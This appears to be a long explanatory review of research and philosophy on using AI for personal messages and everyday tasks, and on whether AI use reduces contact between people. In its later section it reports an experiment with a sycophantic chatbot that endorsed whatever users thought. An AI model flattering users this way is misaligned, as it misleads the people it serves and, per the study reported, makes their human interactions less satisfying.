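Reordering his past purchases probably teaches the daughter very little. She could learn more by asking why he hasn't eaten last week's vegetables. Vallor's argument therefore applies to the attention that goes with the shopping but hardly at all to placing the order. It applies more fully to letters. *The Machine Speaks* raises a related concern about what happens to people's self-knowledge and relationships when they let machines speak for them. Someone who struggles to word an apology may work out what she is sorry for. A person who leaves the attention or the writing to an assistant loses something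 even if the recipient never notices a change.

### Automated affection

In the 2014 Wired article *Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths*, the philosopher Evan Selinger criticised BroApp, a phone app that sent affectionate texts to a man's girlfriend at set times. His main objection was that such apps are deceptive. A loving text in the middle of the day suggests that the man has just thought of his girlfriend. If a timer sent it, he hasn't, and he is treating her wish for his attention as a problem to manage. Selinger also worried that people who automate their messages will think less about what they say to each other.

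The girlfriend would probably still be annoyed if her boyfriend told her about the app, so lying can't be the whole problem.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher assesses this and other objections, starting from how people already delegate to each other. He is happy for an accountant to do his tax return but, following Michael Sandel, thinks that paying someone to write a best man's speech looks disrespectful. He concludes that there are some legitimate concerns about personal AI assistants but no decisive objections. For messages, he thinks an assistant shouldn't replace the sender's conscious engagement if that is what gives the message its value, but may do some good if the value comes from the content or the effect.

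Danaher also describes a "paradox of internal automaticity". People practise skills until they can use them without thinking, and others admire the result. A kind husband may ask his wife about her day out of habit, so it is hard to say why software that asks for him would be worse. One answer is that he formed the habit because he cared about her, and he can start paying attention if she says the day was terrible. Software that only sends the question on a timer can't do that, though an assistant that alerted him to her reply would make the difference smaller.

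Selinger's objection applies to the love letter. It applies to the grocery order only if the father takes the order as a sign that his daughter was thinking of him, as he might if it included his favourite biscuits.

Danaher also sets out an argument for delegating such errands, based on a remark by the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead. People can do only so much thinking, so whatever they save on trivial matters is available for important ones. The writer Nicholas Carr objects that people who lean on AI may lose the ability to think hard about anything. For the daughter, a more immediate doubt is whether she will use the time she saves to think about her father.

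### Second-person authenticity

Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, arguing by text. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it generates and sends them. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, and they express what Jamie means. Kia is persuaded and the argument ends.

Battisti thinks Jamie has done something wrong, but rejects three obvious explanations. Jamie may have hidden the use of ChatGPT, but Kia could be unhappy even if Jamie had been open about it. Jamie made little effort, but nobody blames people who find apologising easy. Jamie may seem uncommitted to the relationship, but someone who knows they express themselves badly might use ChatGPT because they care.

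His own explanation relies on a new kind of authenticity. Philosophers usually take authenticity to mean being true to oneself, which other people have no way of checking. Second-person authenticity is a kind that the other person in the relationship can recognise. It has two conditions:

- The person performs the action, which includes going through the thinking and feeling that it takes.
- The action fits the character that the person has shown in the relationship over time.

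An apology that Jamie could never have written fails the second condition. If ChatGPT learned Jamie's style from old messages, its apology might meet that condition, but it would still fail the first.

Battisti then argues that people enter a relationship because of each other's particular qualities, which creates some duties that only they can carry out. If he has promised to mow the lawn but does it badly, he can pay a gardener. If his partner's sister dies, he can't pay a psychologist to comfort his partner for him, even though the psychologist would do it better. He calls the first duty outcome-based and the second authenticity-based. Lynch's idea of love labour makes a similar distinction, but Battisti adds a test for whether someone has really done the work.

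He lists grocery shopping, mowing and ironing as outcome-based. But in his account the boundary depends on what the two people can reasonably expect of each other, so shopping together could be authenticity-based for some couples. By this standard, the daughter can delegate the order but may still owe her father the call, if both have come to expect it.

One objection is that people have always asked friends for advice about their quarrels. Battisti replies that neither a friend nor ChatGPT does harm by helping Jamie understand the quarrel. Dictating the reply is a problem whether a friend or ChatGPT does it, although software makes this much easier to do often. He also accepts that checking grammar is different from writing the message, and that translation could bring together a couple who don't share a first language.

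These replies make his view more plausible but leave the first condition vague. Someone who rejects four drafts before accepting one that says what she means has done a good deal of thinking and feeling. Shops have also sold birthday cards with printed verses for generations, and most people who get one still regard it as coming from the sender. Battisti says philosophers need to do more work on where the line falls.

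### The woman who bought instant coffee

A grocery list can affect what people think of the shopper. In *Projective Techniques in Marketing Research* (1950), the psychologist Mason Haire investigated why many American women disliked instant coffee. When researchers asked them directly, they said it was the flavour. Haire instead showed women one of two shopping lists and asked them to describe the person who had written it. The lists were identical except that one had Nescafé instant coffee and the other had Maxwell House ground coffee.

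Of the women who saw the Nescafé list, 48% described the shopper as lazy, compared with 4% of those who saw the other list. The share who thought she planned her household badly was also 48%, compared with 12% for the other list. Some called the Nescafé shopper a bad wife. Haire also had interviewers look in women's cupboards, and the women who had described the Nescafé shopper unfavourably were less likely to keep instant coffee.

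Twenty years later, Frederick Webster and Frederick von Pechmann found in *A Replication of the "Shopping List" Study* (1970) that women no longer saw the instant coffee buyer as especially lazy. James Anderson questioned the method in *The Validity of Haire's Shopping List Projective Technique* (1978), because reactions to one item can depend on what else is on the list. Still, the change suggests that people can stop treating a shortcut as a sign of bad character once it becomes normal. Disapproval of AI might fade in the same way, at least for practical jobs.

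### Judging people who use AI

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, asked a modern version of Haire's question. They ran six preregistered studies, with plans recorded in advance, asking 3,935 British participants what they thought of people who had used AI for various tasks. According to Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, the tasks ranged from computer code, recipes and daily schedules to a city tour for a friend, an apology, a marriage proposal and wedding vows.

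People who used AI made a worse impression overall than those who did the work themselves, and the difference was largest for personal tasks. Participants saw someone who used AI for a personal message as lazier, less caring, less authentic, and less trustworthy. They also thought less of the message itself.

The studies varied how people used AI as well as what they used it for. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, compares people who used AI as a tool with people who gave it the whole task, and people who acknowledged using it with people who didn't. The most favourable case was someone who used AI only for ideas and feedback and was open about it. Gonzales reports in *Using AI for apologies could cause 'Canadian Sorry' to lose its soul* that, for love letters, vows and apologies, participants still rated this person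 as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who hadn't used AI. For code and recipes, they thought the person had made less effort but was just as warm and moral.

Claessens and colleagues conclude that people object to the missing effort partly because they take it as a sign that the person cares less and that the words aren't really theirs. This fits signalling theory, which predicts that people trust a signal more when it is harder to send. It also suggests that the daughter has little to fear from telling her father that an assistant orders his food. But the participants were judging people from descriptions, and a father who knows his daughter well has much better evidence of whether she cares.

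*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that ratings of a writer fell further as AI's share of the text rose. The type of help also seems to matter for apologies. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to apologise, but the effect was weaker if AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. This supports Battisti's view that the wrongness is a matter of degree.

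### When a friend gets help

An earlier survey suggests that people object to help in general, not only help from AI. Wei, Kang and Liu (2023), in *What if I Use Help for This?*, asked 114 Americans about 25 things that a close friend might do for them. Each person considered three of these and rated how inappropriate it would be for the friend to get help from an online community such as Reddit, or from an AI system, on a scale from 1 to 7 (most inappropriate).

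| What the friend does for you | Help from people online | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a news story | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Suggests a film to watch together | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Chooses a birthday gift | 3.27 | 3.80 |
| Writes a gratitude letter | 3.37 | 3.90 |
| Recommends recipes | 4.07 | 4.23 |
| Writes supportive messages in a hard time | 4.53 | 5.34 |
| Writes a birthday card | 5.09 | 5.14 |
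| Recommends a romantic partner | 5.82 | 5.55 |

The average rating across activities was 3.78 for help from people and 4.02 for help from AI, both close to the midpoint of 4. People who disapproved of one kind of help usually disapproved of the other. People disapproved more when they thought an activity required sincere effort, and when they saw it as a matter of personal opinion or feeling. These two factors explained only about 11% of the variation in disapproval, so a designer couldn't use them to predict reliably which tasks a particular person would mind.

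Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so small differences between the rows mean little. It would be strange if people really minded help with a birthday card much more than help with a letter of gratitude. But the low scores for gifts and films are useful, because a gift can matter a lot to a friendship even if someone else suggested it.

The same team later asked 208 people to imagine that a friend, Taylor, had help writing them a message. The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships* reports that when AI had helped, people saw less effort in the message and felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it. Help from another person had a similar effect. "People want to know how much you are willing to invest in your friendship," Liu told ScienceBlog.

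Most participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took someone's use of AI as a sign that the person was working on the relationship rather than avoiding effort. One woman nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All the participants had used AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them more sympathetic. The mother had also used AI to work out how to approach her daughter, which is roughly the kind of use Battisti would allow.

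People react more harshly when AI writes the words. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about romantic messages and found that partners who learned AI had helped reacted badly far more often than well. Their reactions seemed to depend mostly on whether they saw the help as a sign of care or thought the sender had handed off something they should have said themselves. People with a grievance are more likely to post on Reddit, so the posts can't show how common either reaction is.

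### Recipients who don't know

In most of these experiments, the researchers told people that AI had been involved, but senders often don't. Zhu and Molnar tested what people think when nobody tells them. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was either a thank-you note from a close friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or feedback on a project. ChatGPT had generated all four emails, but the researchers gave participants different information about who wrote them. Participants then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity and thoughtfulness. The researchers standardised the scores, so zero is roughly the average.

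| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex might have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the whole message | –0.94 |

Learning that AI had written the whole message made a very large difference (1.69 standard deviations). But people who were told nothing about whether Alex had used AI liked Alex just as much as those who believed Alex had written every word. They could easily have suspected AI use, since 45.7% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

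The third group's score gives a rough idea of how suspicious people are when someone raises the possibility. If their impression was an average of the two certain cases, weighted by how likely they thought each was, then:

chance that AI wrote it = (0.13 – 0.39) ÷ (–0.94 – 0.39) ≈ 0.2

They behaved as if there were about a one in five chance. Participants also thought their friends and relatives were less likely than other people to have used AI for messages, which suggests they would be least suspicious of the people closest to them. Zhu and Molnar collected these answers in late 2024, and people may have become warier since.

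Messages that involve AI can improve relationships if nobody suspects it. PsyPost's *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* describes two randomised experiments on smart replies, the short responses that an app suggests during a chat. According to Battisti's summary, people who used the suggestions wrote faster and more positively, and their partners felt closer to them. But people thought worse of a partner they suspected of using the suggestions. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that AI created more closeness than human partners, but only when the researchers labelled it as human.

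The label alone changes how people react, so the quality of the words can't explain these results. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that participants rated AI's responses as more empathic and thought more effort had gone into them, but still chose to hear from a human. Many people evidently want something from each other besides a well-written message.

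### Messages that senders regretted

Senders can also come to feel that a message wasn't theirs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used Claude models to classify the conversations so that no one had to read them.

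One problem the researchers looked for was "action distortion", in which someone leaves a decision or action that involves their values to the AI and ends up acting against those values. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote every message, including the emojis, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It also gave advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users sent the messages with few or no changes.

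The researchers usually couldn't tell whether such users were acting against their own values. They counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as regret. They found such evidence of action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

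The true rate may well be higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. But the 0.018% covers every kind of action, not just personal messages, and the study has no comparable figure for how often people regret messages they wrote themselves. Some users may have been more bothered by how the message was received than by the fact that AI wrote it.

Regret was also not the usual response. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Sharma and colleagues saw a moderate or severe risk of distortion. A developer would not have known from these ratings that some users would later feel regret.

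This research tests only whether users acted on their own values. If the daughter's assistant writes a birthday message that says exactly what she thinks, that doesn't count as distortion, even if her father would have minded. The grocery order wouldn't either, because the researchers treat help with low-stakes tasks as harmless.

### Losing something without finding out

The experiments show that someone who uses AI for a personal message risks a worse reputation if the recipient finds out. They can't show whether a recipient who never finds out has lost anything. Zhu and Molnar's uninformed participants were content, which could mean that the message did them no harm or that they didn't know about the harm.

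In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a man whose friends betray him behind his back is harmed even if they are polite to his face and he never finds out. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal was already bad for the person. By the same reasoning, a father who wants to hear from his daughter doesn't get what he wants when software writes to him, however happy the messages make him. People who believe that only experiences matter will disagree, and a survey of recipients can't settle the question.

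Some losses are real on either view. The father may tell the assistant writing as his daughter that he has been dizzy, and believe that she now knows. If she only skimmed the exchange, he is relying on attention she hasn't given. She also misses whatever she would have learned by thinking about what to say to him.

The sender may also feel a loss. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people who imagined using AI to write birthday cards, love letters and other messages to loved ones felt guiltier than those who imagined writing them themselves. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) found that creative work people had made with AI seemed less authentic and less full of love than work made without it, even after adjusting for effort. Both findings are about how the sender feels, so they don't depend on anyone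 else knowing AI was used.

AI help can also disadvantage people who never use it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) warns that as AI help becomes common, everyone may have to express more warmth to make the same impression. A plain note that a son wrote himself could then seem cold compared with the messages his sister's assistant sends.

Disclosing the use of AI avoids deceiving the recipient but exposes the sender to disapproval. The daughter might ask herself whether she would be comfortable telling her father who wrote the message. Reluctance would be a reason to think again, but it wouldn't prove that she was depriving him of anything. A housewife in 1950, for example, might have hidden her Nescafé from the neighbours, but she did her family no wrong by serving it.

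## Does using AI for practical tasks reduce contact with other people?

When a daughter asks a chatbot something she would once have asked her father, he doesn't hear from her, as he would if she had used AI to write him a message. Neither of them is likely to notice the lost contact. One way to measure how much contact people lose like this is to take AI away from regular users and see whether they talk to others more.

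### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment between May and July 2026 with 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 participants to stop using AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether participants had used their ChatGPT accounts on any device. Because both groups gave up AI, participants were less likely to guess which result the researchers expected.

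Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection.

Participants answered surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks. On most other days they reported how many people they dealt with and how long they spent socialising and working. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

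| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | –0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the experiment | –0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | No |
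| Time spent working per day | –0.05 | No |

Emotional state and general well-being did not clearly change either, so people felt less lonely without feeling noticeably happier.

These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, someone who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The gaps between the groups in number of interactions and time spent socialising did grow over time, as one would expect if people need time to pick up old habits.

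The follow-up result is harder to interpret. Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered another survey, and those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely. They also said they were using AI less than the others, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no clear difference. The survey covered loneliness, mood and AI use but not social life, so nobody knows whether the people who gave up AI for longer were still seeing more people.

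### Free time and requests for help

AI could in principle increase contact with other people by helping users finish work faster, which would leave them more time for friends. If so, taking it away should lengthen their working hours and reduce their time with friends. In this experiment, when users lost access to AI, their working hours did not clearly change and their social contact rose, which suggests that they had not been spending whatever time AI saved them with other people.

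Zhao and colleagues think AI may displace social contact, both by taking up time people could spend with each other and by answering questions they might otherwise take to someone they know.

At the end of the experiment, the people who had gone two weeks without AI described in their own words how their social lives had changed, and the researchers used a language model to sort the answers into themes. Little or no change was reported in 42.3% of answers, improvement in 41.5%, and a mixed or negative change in 8.8%. In 18.8% of answers, people said they had sought out more interaction, for instance by staying longer in conversations. In 9.2%, they mentioned free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices. Only 7.7% said they had asked people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

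If everyone who finished the experiment answered this question, 7.7% is about 20 people. The true share could be higher, since someone who asked a colleague one extra question may not have thought it worth mentioning. But there is little direct evidence that people went back to asking each other for help, and at least as much evidence that they just had more time.

Another result slightly supports the idea that AI replaces help from other people, rather than mainly taking up time. If time were the main factor, those who used AI for the most hours should have gained the most from stopping, but they didn't. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, whatever their daily use. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, which would fit a gradual loss of the habit of asking others. However, people weren't randomly assigned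 to open accounts early, so early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that people whose social lives had improved after one week were less lonely at the end. The link was stronger for satisfaction with social contact than for time spent socialising. They randomised AI use but not socialising, so people who were already feeling less lonely may have been more willing to go out.

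### Limits of the experiment

Of the people asked to give up AI for one day, 74.3% finished the main study, compared with 85.9% of those asked to give it up for two weeks. The most likely reason is money, since participants could earn $80 for lasting two weeks but only $5.71 for the single day, on top of $22.25 for the surveys. If the people who left the one-day group were mainly those with busy social lives, the remaining members would look lonelier than the original group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the kinds of people who tended to leave, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

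Participants also rated their own loneliness and knew how long they had gone without AI, so those who had just completed two weeks may have wanted to believe that it did some good. But that wish would probably have led them to report a better mood as well, and on average they did not.

The study was also small for the effect it found on loneliness. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. When a study finds an effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, the estimate is often too high, because an underestimate would not have been statistically significant. The repeated surveys made the results more precise, which reduced this risk but did not remove it.

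The experiment also excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to go without AI, who were probably the people who relied on it most. It took away every use of AI, not only the practical ones. About four in five participants had used AI for social purposes at least once, so a few may have turned to friends because they had lost a chatbot they liked talking to.

I would not expect any of these problems to explain away the whole result, which held up in several measures of social contact.

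The experiment is fair evidence that giving up AI makes regular users slightly less lonely, at least for a month, but much weaker evidence that practical questions are the reason. A month is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Robert Kraut, a co-author, led the *Internet Paradox* research, which initially found harms that had largely faded a few years later.

### Asking a colleague

Some participants brainstormed with colleagues when they couldn't use ChatGPT. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) suggest that brainstorming is also the task for which office workers are most ready to replace each other with AI. They asked 248 Americans who regularly used AI at work to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. Each person read ten scenarios, eight in which they had used AI for part of the job and two in which they hadn't, which produced 2,444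 usable ratings. After each scenario, they rated how much they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback, and how comfortable they would be involving that colleague.

Using AI lowered people's intention to ask other people for help by 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and their sense of connection by 0.25 points. The intention to ask for help fell by 0.41 points for brainstorming and 0.26 for checking a draft. The drops for finding information and getting reassurance were smaller and could have been due to chance. People rarely wanted to bother a colleague for a fact, even without AI, and many thought only someone who knew the project could reassure them about it.

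It made no clear difference whether the worker had used AI for support or had handed it the whole task. For this kind of work, delegating to AI may not reduce contact any more than asking it for advice. In both cases, the worker may feel that the problem is solved.

Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation mattered more. Workers who used AI privately scored 0.31 points lower on help-seeking than those who used it in a shared workspace. Half of the AI scenarios were private, so it is possible to estimate roughly how each compares with using no AI:

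private AI: –0.24 – 0.15 = –0.39

shared AI: –0.24 + 0.15 = –0.09

On these figures, most of the loss disappears when colleagues can see the work. Participants said they wouldn't have to explain the problem from scratch, and the colleague could see they had already tried to solve it. But those advantages come from sharing the work, and the scenarios without AI did not mention a shared workspace. Workers might be just as willing to ask for help if colleagues could see a draft written without AI. Chow and colleagues add that sharing can burden the helper, who has to read a long exchange with a chatbot before they can help.

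All these ratings measure intentions toward an invented colleague. In a real office, a worker might pass a colleague's desk and ask anyway, or intend to ask and never do it. People also rated scenarios with and without AI one after another, which may have encouraged them to give different answers.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many said that Claude had become the first place they took questions that used to go to colleagues. One said that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, but also that they asked far more questions than before. If someone asks five times as many questions as before and takes 80% of them to Claude, they still ask colleagues the same number as they used to.

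About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together. Others saw less of their colleagues but disagreed about whether this was a loss. Some were glad not to take up other people's time, while one disliked how often the answer to a question was "have you asked Claude?" The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Staff at a company that makes an AI assistant are also unlikely to be typical, although the models they used in 2025 were much weaker than today's.

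### Meetings and email

Records of what people did at work show less change. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and video meetings. Software logged their activity for about six months.

Workers with Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email but replied to about as many email conversations as before. Those who used it regularly saved an estimated 3.6 hours of email time a week, or 31%. Time in meetings, which averaged 5.2 hours a week, did not clearly change.

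More than 90% of software developers surveyed in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reported no change in how often they had meetings or how long they spent in them, whether they used AI often or rarely.

This seems to contradict the accounts from Anthropic, but meetings may be the wrong thing to measure. Dillon and colleagues point out that a worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, whereas shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement. Typically, only about 12% of a worker's closest colleagues had Copilot. One person can also decide not to ask a colleague a quick question in person, so by the same reasoning these questions should be among the first interactions to disappear, but the logs did not record them. The experiment also ran from 2023 to 2024 with an early version of Copilot, and workers without Copilot could use ChatGPT.

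### Students who stop asking each other

University courses keep better records of questions. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) reports the number of discussion forum posts and visits to office hours, when students can get help in person, for one large computing course. The averages below are those numbers divided by enrolment.

| Term | Forum posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
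|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 1.9 | No data |
| Autumn 2023 | 2.0 | No data |
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Posts fell by more than half and visits by nearly half before both partly recovered. The recovery came in the first term when the course officially allowed AI, which is evidence against the idea that permission to use AI kept students away. But the course also began letting students retake assessments that term, which may have given them a new reason to seek help. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to AI.

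Interviews suggest how AI could reduce contact between people. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, spoke to 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said AI was now involved in the help they got from other students. One said that when she admitted she was struggling, she was told to ask ChatGPT. Another put her friends' questions to ChatGPT and passed on the answers, and was embarrassed when they thanked her. A student who had never used AI still lost some of her friends' help, because they sent her AI-generated code whenever she asked for a hint.

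Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their community, such as isolation or class chat groups going quiet. For one student, being miserable together over a hard assignment had been part of the friendship. He said that asking a friend was more comforting, but that nobody would ask once ChatGPT had solved the problem.

Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal. Students may also notice the change more easily in others than in themselves. One said AI had made his classmates less social but had affected him "only a little bit", and that he still asked his friends how they had solved a problem. If most students would say the same, some of them must be misjudging either their classmates or themselves.

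Some of the lost contact was probably worth little. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that a professor noticed far fewer emails and office visits about logistics when students could ask a course chatbot questions at any hour. Few students will miss emailing a professor about a deadline, but a visit about a deadline can turn into a conversation about the subject of the course, and the professor would have no record of how many such conversations were lost.

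### Questions to strangers online

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found no decline in a much larger dataset. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* counted posts in 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal, medical or technical advice. It compared the first six months after ChatGPT's launch with the same months a year earlier, and used 90 hobby communities to allow for changes across Reddit as a whole. Posts asking for information rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The increase could be chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

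Earlier studies had found that activity fell by about 8% in Reddit advice communities and 25% on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Ibrahim and Zaki examined how such results might arise by repeating their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Any apparent effects at those dates had to come from trends already under way, and some were as large as the published ones. For example, communities for idle curiosity lost 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's launch, but they had been shrinking at about that rate for years. The forum posts in the computing course could have been falling for similar reasons.

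AI-written posts could also have kept the total steady. Software for detecting AI text suggested that the share of posts written by AI rose only two or three percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones, probably too little to hide a fall of 8%. The main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI. The number of posts was higher still in 2024 and 2025, but by then Google had signed a deal with Reddit and changed how its search results used the site, so the later rise is weak evidence about AI's effect.

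People who ask strangers for help may have nobody closer who knows the answer. The daughter could stop asking her father about a leaking tap and still post a legal question on Reddit. A steady number of questions there is good evidence that people still want to ask other humans for advice, but it doesn't show whether families and friends ask each other as often as before.

### Contact that becomes less satisfying

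People can also spend as much time with others but enjoy it less. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot, which supported whatever they thought, and others with a neutral one. Over the three weeks, the first group's satisfaction with their social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the second. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

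Both groups in this experiment used AI, so the difference between them is due to flattery rather than AI use in general. The conversations were about matters such as ending a friendship, not recipes or spreadsheets.

In an earlier part of the same research, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate what kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from AI. They wanted far more understanding and care from people than from AI, but there was no clear difference for practical advice and new perspectives. This suggests that practical questions are the easiest for people to take to AI instead. The daughter would probably never choose a chatbot over her father for affection, but if she only rings him with practical questions, taking those to a chatbot may also mean losing the affection that comes with the calls.

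### The people who no longer get asked

Nearly all of these studies question people who need help, and the people who used to give it may see things differently. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, but accepted that they now got better answers and learned faster. An experienced student told Hou and colleagues that newcomers had much less contact with older students. The newcomers may not know what they are missing, because a conversation with someone more experienced can bring up things they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

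Asking for help also creates a small debt. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Zhai and Qu in which workers felt less indebted after getting help from AI than from a colleague, and so expected to use AI more in future. This is a relief for the worker, but in the families di Leonardo studied, such debts gave people a reason to get back in touch.

Some people don't want to be asked for help. Zhao and colleagues counted more social contact when participants gave up AI, but did not survey the people those participants contacted. A call to a mother who was delighted to be asked about a recipe would have counted the same as a question to a colleague who had to stop work for the third time that morning.

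## Which tasks do people want to keep for themselves?

Surveys about delegation tend to question the person who would hand a task to AI, not the person the task is for, such as a mother or a colleague. They show fairly consistently that people want to keep the tasks they enjoy, but it is much less clear whether people also want to keep tasks for someone else's sake.

### Forty-five everyday tasks

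*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

| Area of life | Average desired automation | Examples of tasks |
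|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels, making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, translation |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, planning small repairs |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling subscriptions, budgeting |
| Work | 1.96 | Claiming expenses, reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Keeping track of medication, planning workouts |
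| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, editing videos |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress |

Across all areas, people wanted AI to do the whole task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. For emotional support, 31.8% of answers were "none".

People who wanted at least some automation also described how they wanted the AI to help. About two thirds of these descriptions asked for help or suggestions, nearly half asked the AI to do the task for them, and a quarter asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work but a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly asked for this kind of control, though. Having the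 final say also wouldn't protect a relationship, since the daughter could approve every grocery order without speaking to her father.

The survey covered some household tasks that people ask their relatives about, such as recipes and repairs. It measured how much people would trust an AI agent, a human worker or a team of both to do each task, but not whether they would otherwise have asked a relative.

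### What counted as communication

People wanted AI to do the whole task in 25.3% of the answers about communication, the highest share for any area. This could suggest that many people would happily let AI talk to their friends and families for them. But Wheeler and colleagues' appendix lists the five communication tasks:

- drafting messages, emails or everyday chat replies
- translating documents or conversations
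- summarising meetings, calls or long text conversations
- arranging appointments with providers
- dealing with customer service

Of the five communication tasks, only drafting is likely to include many personal messages, and it also covers work email. Each of the 289 respondents rated one task chosen at random, so about 58 rated drafting. About 73 respondents (25.3%) wanted AI to do everything, but that group could include all of the people who rated drafting or none of them. The 25.3% therefore doesn't show how many people want AI to write their messages.

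The written descriptions suggest that the more procedural tasks raised the figure. People asked the AI to do the task itself in 76.8% of descriptions for appointments and 70.4% for translation, compared with 48.0% across all tasks. Few people would feel much loss if software waited on hold with the phone company for them.

Even a separate figure for drafting messages would combine very different cases, such as a reply to a landlord and a condolence letter. Recipients mind AI's involvement much more in personal messages than in practical ones.

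### Unpleasant chores

People most want to hand over work they dislike. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do various activities for them. The survey covered 2,090 activities, with 50 ratings for each. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and playing games scored lowest. The researchers used the results to choose 1,000 activities for testing robots in simulation.

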